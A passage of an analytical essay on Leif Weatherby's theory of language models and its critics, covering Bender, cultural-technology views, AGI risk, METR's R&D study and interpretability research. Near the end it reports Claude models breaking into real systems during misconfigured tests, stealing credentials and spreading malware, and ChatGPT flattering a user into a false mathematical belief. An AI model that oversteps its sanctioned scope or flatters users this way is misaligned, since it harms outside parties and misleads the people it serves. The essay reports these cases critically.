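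The linguist Tim Hunter objected that this last comparison misses Chomsky's point. Chomsky contrasts rules that count words with rules that depend on phrases, and placing a marker right next to its verb requires no knowledge of phrases. Two further studies in 2025 went beyond English. Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested 12 languages from four families and found that GPT-2 usually learned the real language more easily than its altered version, though it learned some altered languages more easily than some real ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues tried a wider set of languages and alterations. In most cases their model learned both versions equally easily, and no measure they tried separated the possible languages from the impossible ones.

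Chomsky was wrong about randomly scrambled text, which has fewer patterns for any learner to find. On the subtler rules, which matter more to linguists, the results are mixed but somewhat favor his view. All three studies used the same small model from 2019, so they provide little evidence about larger ones. Weatherby's theory doesn't depend on the outcome. He holds that a model captures the language people have already written, and it could do that even if it could learn an inhuman language just as easily.

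### Bender's octopus

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, starts her critique from communication. She and Alexander Koller published the octopus thought experiment in 2020. In it, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, which a highly intelligent octopus taps. The octopus has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns and in time can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

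Small talk goes well. Then the remaining islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how it works on the other island. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it can only send a vague, encouraging reply. Finally the islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus has no useful answer.

Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2 and got nonsense. A current chatbot gives sensible advice, but it was trained on a great deal of text about bears, and their argument depends on their definitions of form and meaning rather than on the quality of the answer. Bender (2024) repeated these definitions in a lecture. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They treat this relation as a set of pairs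 (*e*, *i*), in which *e* is an expression and *i* is what the speaker intends to communicate. Understanding *e* in a given context means recovering *i*, but the octopus receives only *e*.

Both sides appeal to Saussure. Bender (2026), in slides for another lecture, cites him for the idea that a sign pairs a form with a meaning, and points out that a language model's training supplies only forms. But Saussure's signified is a concept whose limits depend on the other signs in the language, so Weatherby can answer that relations among forms already carry much of the information about meaning. Bender can't use Saussure to support the claim that meaning lies outside language, but her point about intent doesn't depend on him.

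In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave the argument its slogan in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by probability). The paper defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning", as quoted in Robots for the Rest of Us. It also criticised the models' environmental harm and the prejudices in their training text. Google had fired two of the four by the time the paper came out, according to Startwords' *Parrots*.

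Bender argues that even if the output means nothing, a prejudiced paragraph can hurt people because readers supply the meaning. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) explains that people interpret words by considering what the author knows and believes, and asking what such a person must have been trying to convey, rather than by unpacking a meaning the author packed into them. Readers do this by reflex, so with a chatbot they imagine "a mind that isn't there". Bender traces this back to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which turned users' statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was a program, but still asked him to leave the room while she typed.

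Kirschenbaum sides with Weatherby through a joke in his review of *Language Machines*. He swears early on, then asks whether readers were really just trying to grasp his communicative intent. Perhaps they were, since swearing in a scholarly journal is funny because the reader pictures a professor choosing to do it.

Bender's criterion hasn't changed since 2020, so the accusation of shifting the line doesn't fit her either. The second half of Weatherby's formula, "more truly", fits better, because she makes intent part of the definition of meaning, so no text a machine could write would count as evidence against her. Her 2026 article is also out of date in describing the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as "only manipulating linguistic form". These models also take in photographs, unlike the octopus in her thought experiment, which has access only to text.

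### Who meant it?

The critics' best reply is that intent matters for how people should use a text, even if a system of signs can work without intent. Vanderbilt's message about the Michigan State shooting was in good English, but it caused an outcry because condolences are supposed to come from a person. Weatherby describes the message as typical university boilerplate, which doesn't explain the offence.

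Bender makes a similar argument about decisions, drawing on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of how computers obscure responsibility. Many people build, buy and run a system, so each can blame another. Software companies disclaim liability in their licences, people accept bugs as normal, and they blame the computer because it is the most immediate cause. When software turns down a claim for benefits, somebody is still responsible, but the claimant will struggle to find out who. A theory of signs can describe the wording of the refusal, but that doesn't help the claimant.

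Readers of Farrell's review raised two related objections. One reader argued that AI makes it harder to tell when a person has done the work, as with a student's essay, but doesn't erode human authenticity. Another, who had studied semiotics at Bologna when Umberto Eco taught there, recalled that structuralists had already tried to explain meaning without intentions. Eco's early example of a code was a device that measures the water level behind a dam and sends a signal to open it. His later books are about the guesses readers make about what somebody is trying to say, because even simple sentences proved hard to interpret without them.

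LLMs have weakened that second objection. Bender borrows an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence." If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" refers to the protestors instead of the police, and a French translator has to choose a different pronoun. Bender says that textual patterns can only approximate this step, and that the general case requires understanding and social knowledge. Current models routinely get such sentences right, so a good deal of what seemed to require betting on intentions could be worked out from the text. The critics' reply still stands on responsibility, which the text does not provide.

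### Cultural technologies

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik comes much closer to Weatherby's view. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 article in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans reject the view that LLMs are intelligent agents. They compare LLMs to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others have learned.

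Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, gives the example that someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing, through the machine, with the people who wrote hundreds of earlier letters. Shalizi also retells a story about Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who in January 1956 had a program for proving theorems but no computer to run it on. They gave index cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, and each person carried out one subroutine or stood in for part of the memory. The group proved the theorems, although nobody needed to understand the whole proof. Weatherby could use the same story to show that a system can produce meaningful results that no one inside it intends.

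In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, published in August 2025 on the newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell compared four versions of the idea:

| View | Main figures | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| Gopnikism | Gopnik, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy | Culture stores what people have found out about the world, and LLMs help to pass it on. |
| Interactionism | Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier | The effect of LLMs depends on how human minds interpret their output. |
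| Structuralism | Weatherby | Language is a system that works independently of the world and of speakers' intentions. |
| Role play | Murray Shanahan | An LLM can play any of the characters in its training text, with no true self behind them. |

Interactionists use evolution to explain why people imagine a mind behind a language model's text, as Bender says they do. People detect agents so readily that they see faces in clouds and gods in thunder, and until recently every sentence they heard came from a person. Shanahan illustrates role play with the game Twenty Questions. A person chooses an object before answering, whereas an LLM starts with many possible objects, and each answer it gives rules some out. Farrell leaves open which view is right and asks which questions each helps answer.

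Gopnik and Weatherby disagree about where culture gets its value. Gopnik holds that people gain knowledge by acting on the world and seeing what happens, so a system that only compresses their records can pass discoveries on but is poorly equipped to make new ones. In one experiment, she, Yiu and Kosoy asked children, adults and models how to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. Children and adults chose well, picking the round-bottomed teapot, more often than the models did. Weatherby rejects the idea that language must rest on contact with the world. Farrell says Weatherby turns what Gopnik sees as a flaw into an essential feature of something new.

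The charge of remainder humanism fits this group least. The *Science* article credits "humans, and other animals" with the ability to perceive a changing world, revise their models of it and set new goals, so it doesn't reserve these abilities for humans. A machine could also pass the teapot test, and the models that failed it date from 2023. Models that run code and learn from the results already get some of the feedback that Gopnik found missing. Shalizi went further, writing that LLMs don't reason or plan and lack goals even in the sense that a thermostat has them. That claim is harder to defend for systems that write out a plan, test it and revise it.

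### Weatherby's own remainder

Weatherby also reserves something for people. He accepts that models can produce poetry, but he thinks only writers with an intention can produce poems. This looks very much like his own formula for remainder humanism, in which the machine does x but people do it more truly. Hofstadter gave up the idea that chess requires thought, and Weatherby has likewise given up the idea that language requires it.

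Weatherby could reply that he doesn't make intention the essence of language. He makes it part of the definition of a poem, whereas Bender makes it part of the definition of meaning, so for her a chatbot's sonnet has no meaning until a reader supplies one. His view has the advantage of letting a literary critic discuss the sonnet's rhymes, clichés and politics without deciding whether anyone meant them. It also means he disagrees with Bender less than he suggests, because both believe that the model has no intention and that its output still affects readers.

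The distinction is hard to apply to poems that people make with a model. Suppose someone asks for forty sonnets, throws away thirty-nine and changes the last line of the one that's left. By Weatherby's definition the result is probably a poem, since a person arranged it on purpose. If the same person publishes the first sonnet unread, it probably isn't a poem, even if the words are identical. A reader can't tell which it is from the page alone, and would have to ask the person who published it.

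## Why does he reject talk of AGI, superintelligence and machine minds?

Weatherby criticizes people who overrate LLMs as harshly as those who dismiss them. Some expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches human abilities in every area. Others fear that AGI would lead to a superintelligence that kills everyone. He thinks both groups mistake a record of human culture for a mind. In 2026 he made the same criticism of researchers who look for concepts inside the models.

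### The performance fallacy

In *Our Spreadsheet Overlords*, which The Ideas Letter published in May 2025, Weatherby coined the term "performance fallacy" for the mistake of treating optimization as intelligence itself. Engineers pick a task that seems to require intelligence and build a system that does it very well. People get excited, then decide the task didn't require intelligence after all, and the engineers move on to another.

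His first example is chess. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a full match in 1997, but nobody accepted it as a fellow intelligence. People expected Go to be different, until Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. (Weatherby dates the match to 2015, but it took place in March 2016.) His latest example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one pattern of coloured squares into another. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87%, and Weatherby asks whether "87% intelligent" means anything.

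Weatherby blames this talk on one reading of Alan Turing's 1950 paper on the imitation game. The Loebner Prize treated the game as a test to pass, and for about 30 years it rewarded the most convincing chatbot. Weatherby notes that Turing imagined asking a machine to do sums, play chess and write a poem about the Forth Bridge, which suggests that Turing thought of intelligence as a whole. Weatherby also writes that Turing would have counted a machine as intelligent if it fooled people about two-thirds of the time. Turing's figure was closer to 30%, and he was predicting how often machines would fool people by about 2000.

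The argument works well against a system that does only one thing, such as Deep Blue. But people who expect AGI are making a claim about range. If they mean a single system that can do most of what people can do, they are claiming only performance and haven't confused it with anything else. Weatherby also has trouble saying what the models lack. He describes them as "lacking any spark of intelligence", yet he told Manley he wasn't sure intelligence was a coherent idea, and if it isn't, he can't say that a machine lacks it.

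Some newer tests have scores that are easier to interpret. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which means a client could have accepted its work on about two projects in five. The essay's examples of what agents do, filling a grocery order and booking a holiday, now look dated. But the agent still failed on most of the projects, and the score doesn't measure intelligence or understanding.

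Mathematics is a harder case for Weatherby, because an open problem has no known solution to draw on. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared in November 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. This decades-old problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. Claude found a counterexample, so the answer is no, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months.

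Weatherby wrote that what people take for intelligence is "an unimaginably large cultural document", but these proofs were not in that document. He could answer that the models recombined techniques that were in it, as mathematicians also do, and that training on problems with checkable answers is a form of optimisation. This answer would preserve his distinction between optimisation and intelligence, but it would also mean that no mathematical result could be evidence against that distinction.

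### AI as bureaucracy

Weatherby thinks a machine can be dangerous without having a mind. He calls LLMs "far more capable" and more dangerous than people who talk of "fancy autocomplete" allow. He expects much of the danger to come from office work.

Weatherby calls an LLM a "semantic spreadsheet" because it can turn a table into a memo, or a written request into code that changes the table. He keeps a spreadsheet of his department's students, with their names, email addresses and graduation dates. Excel can store and sort these entries but can't interpret them, so a person has to read the sheet and write any memo about it. The philosopher Ian Hacking described an "avalanche of printed numbers" that began in the 1820s, and governments have struggled to interpret their data ever since. Weatherby thinks LLMs offer at least the illusion of catching up.

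His main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), through which Elon Musk set out to cut US federal agencies and payments in 2025. DOGE wanted to introduce AI agents into government systems, and it held a hackathon with the analytics company Palantir to build a single interface to the tax authority's data. Weatherby imagines an official typing a request to list all Marxist citizens, cut off their payments and report their locations to the immigration authorities. He argues that talk of machine intelligence gives cover for such acts, because people who believe the hype will let AI into their tax and health insurance records.

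The imagined request shows why a tool can be dangerous without having a mind. The same order would once have required many clerks, and some might have refused. But DOGE is weaker evidence of what LLMs had already done, because people with access to the databases made the cuts, and Weatherby thought AI was still too limited to carry out a general audit well. The bureaucratic uses of AI also don't count against AGI, since a system that took over most office work would be closer to AGI.

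### "An event that is not occurring"

Weatherby told Manley that people who fear extinction are trying to survive "an event that is not occurring", the emergence of superintelligence. He mainly meant the rationalists, an internet movement around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He groups these "doomers" with the boosters who welcome superintelligence and calls both remainder humanists. He says both accept that machines are better than people at everything, then ask what to do with the "tiny patch" that remains.

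The label "remainder humanism" doesn't fit people like Yudkowsky well, because they expect machines to surpass people at everything and so don't believe any ability will remain uniquely human. Yudkowsky wants people to survive whether or not they are better than machines at anything.

In a passage of *Language Machines* that Farrell quotes, Weatherby compares these fears to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses an astronaut's order. He sees in them a nearly omniscient machine that malfunctions with "a sprinkle of malice", hidden behind "a wall of fictitious numbers". He has a point about the numbers, because nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction against past cases, but the argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on such estimates.

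Weatherby offers a social explanation in *Automate the C-Suite*, a later essay for The Ideas Letter. He argues that optimisation and machine learning have made executives logically redundant, since their job is to make decisions and companies now build machines to do that. His example is Project Vend, in which Anthropic put a version of Claude in charge of a vending machine. It ordered a live fish, gave away a PlayStation and lost money. Anthropic then added a second model as chief executive, which lectured the first about discipline and chatted with it at night about "eternal transcendence". Weatherby still takes the ambition seriously, and he sees stories of AI turning people into paper clips as myths of a ruling class that senses it is no longer needed.

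This might explain why some billionaires like stories about the apocalypse, but people who fear a danger can still be right about it. It also does little to explain the views of researchers who have no company to lose.

Whether the event is occurring depends partly on how it is defined. People who expect superintelligence usually think it will arrive through AI that speeds up AI research. The most direct evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

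The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Weatherby can still say that nobody has built a superintelligence, but his claim that nothing of the kind is under way is much harder to defend than it was in 2025.

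### Goals without minds

Farrell summarizes the book as saying that language has biases but no goals, and that the same is true of a model of language. Farrell's example is English, which people can blame for many things but which will never decide to turn them into paper clips. This summary fits Weatherby's theory of language.

The comparison with English leaves out a model's later training. In *Automate the C-Suite*, Weatherby himself notes that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems over long chains of reasoning. English isn't trained this way. The rewards favour whatever gets the task done, so a model can learn to keep pursuing a result when its first attempt fails.

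Risk researchers use "goal" in this practical sense. Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Yudkowsky on the extinction case, discussed it on the podcast Clearer Thinking in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (October 2025). In their view, developers grow a system through training instead of crafting it, so it may acquire drives that nobody chose. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who invented contraception. A system with such drives could be dangerous without having feelings or malice. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with builders who put a skyscraper on an ant heap without wanting to kill any ants. Newport thinks Yudkowsky is often sloppy or hyperbolic, but the comparison does answer Weatherby's remark about malice.

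The argument still needs support for the claims that a system could become powerful enough to treat people like ants and that its drives would survive correction. Events in 2026 bear only on the earlier step, whether a model will pursue an end in ways its developers didn't want. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet* reports that one model stole credentials and another uploaded malware that 15 systems downloaded. An older model kept attacking after it suspected its target was real.

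Anthropic blamed poor operational security, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

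"Bias" is a poor word for what the models did in these break-ins. They worked towards a particular result and took harmful steps to reach it, which is what the risk argument means by pursuing a goal. Weatherby could point out that people had asked for all the break-ins, or something very like them, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. If anything, the models pursued their tasks too hard, rather than rebelling like HAL. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as its four. The break-ins don't show that a model has long-term aims of its own.

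### Factor analysis and IQ

In *Reify This* (June 2026), Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht criticise a different way of finding minds in machines. They published the essay a month after Pope Leo XIV called for more interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. They accuse the field of reification, or treating an abstraction as if it were a real thing.

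They take their model from Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), which criticised the early psychologists of IQ. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and factor analysis looks for a smaller set of hidden variables that would account for this. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the correlations between three tests are as follows:

| Pair of tests | Correlation | What one factor predicts |
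|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.8 |
| Vocabulary and puzzles | 0.63 | 0.9 × 0.7 |
| Arithmetic and puzzles | 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.7 |

A single factor that correlates at 0.9 with vocabulary, 0.8 with arithmetic and 0.7 with puzzles reproduces the whole table. Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt took such a factor to be a real thing, general intelligence. But a hundred unrelated small skills could produce the same table if the tests shared enough of them. Gould also stressed that L.L. Thurstone had analysed mental tests differently and found several separate abilities instead of a general one. We cannot tell from the mathematics which description is true.

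Weatherby and colleagues add that anyone could extract a component from data on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews. That's true, but if the four variables are unrelated, the largest component will account for little more than a quarter of the variation. A large component shows that the variables are correlated, but not why.

### From IQ to Golden Gate Claude

Their main target is the sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal numbers. At a chosen layer, the model represents each token as a long vector, *x*. The autoencoder tries to rebuild it as a sum:

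*x* ≈ *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a fixed direction called a feature, and each *h* measures how active that feature is. Training reduces the error and penalises activity, so only a few of the millions of features are active at once. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

Weatherby and colleagues call this a modern form of factor analysis. They especially object to Anthropic having Claude write the names. In the results of later experiments by other researchers, Weatherby and colleagues found the sentence "Homer takes us on an epic journey" filed under "numeric values and related words". They compare the result to the fictional encyclopedia in an essay by Jorge Luis Borges, which sorts animals into groups such as stray dogs, mermaids and those belonging to the Emperor.

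The analogy is weakest where researchers can intervene, because Spearman couldn't turn up a person's general intelligence and watch the test scores change. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the equivalent with Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a feature that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value and asked the model what it was, it answered that it was the bridge. They also found a feature for errors in computer code. Turning it up made the model predict an error message for correct code, and pushing it far below zero made the model treat faulty code as if it worked.

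So these features affect what the model does. The experiment doesn't prove that each one is a concept, or that the names are right. Setting a feature to ten times its normal maximum may also produce effects that never occur in ordinary use, and a few striking cases are weak evidence about millions of other features.

Researchers in the field have raised similar doubts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper reports that sparse autoencoders, and even some causal tests, can also produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.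 Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates and test them against alternatives. The blog Astral Codex Ten adds that teams mapping the same model got different results, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

### The dispute over single neurons

In autumn 2026, researchers asked again why they needed autoencoders. They had started using them because single neurons seemed to have unrelated functions. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons.

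Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, the image network behind much of the early research. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata says most neurons in much larger models are understandable too.

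testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, describes a related Goodfire result for language models, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the prediction error by only 2.9%. The post praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs.

The dispute helps Weatherby's side because much of the field, including Cammarata, had taken superposition as established. If Cammarata is right, researchers spent years working on a problem caused mostly by poor designs and weak tools. But Cammarata's conclusion is the opposite of the one Weatherby's side draws. If most neurons have a recognisable function, researchers can study parts of the network itself, and the comparison with a statistical summary like IQ is much weaker.

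### Automated reification

The second half of *Reify This* extends the charge from researchers to chatbots and their users. It starts with Claude's constitution, a document of about 24,000 words that describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and that the company uses in training. Weatherby and colleagues think Anthropic is trying to write a fictional person into existence. They say it mistakes "a probability distribution for a reasoning soul", though they acknowledge that the company is openly agnostic about whether such an entity exists. Anthropic doesn't need to know whether it does to train a model to behave consistently.

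Their other example is Allan Brooks, a father in Toronto who spent three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had invented a field of mathematics called "chronoarithmics". It began when he remarked that pi seemed "like a 2D approach to a 4D world". ChatGPT told him he had found a deep tension between mathematics and physical reality. The mathematician Terence Tao said the chatbot was blurring technical terms with their everyday meanings. Weatherby and colleagues argue that chatbots do this by design, supplying an idea close enough to the user's own to feel like a discovery. They think the same thing happens when researchers ask Claude to name its features.

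They call this "automated reification" and doubt that scepticism can stop it. Gould's readers could stop believing in general intelligence, but a chatbot will always produce another idea. They draw on Karl Marx and György Lukács, who argued that capitalism makes relations between people look like relations between things. They conclude that only a change in the technology, its mathematics and the society around it would help, and they expect regulation or profit sharing to solve marginal problems at best.

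This is too pessimistic about checking. The formal version of Claude's invariant subspace proof had to pass software that rejects any invalid step, however convincing the surrounding prose. Brooks had no such test at first. According to *The New York Times*, he began to doubt chronoarithmics after another chatbot, Google's Gemini, told him it was almost certainly false.
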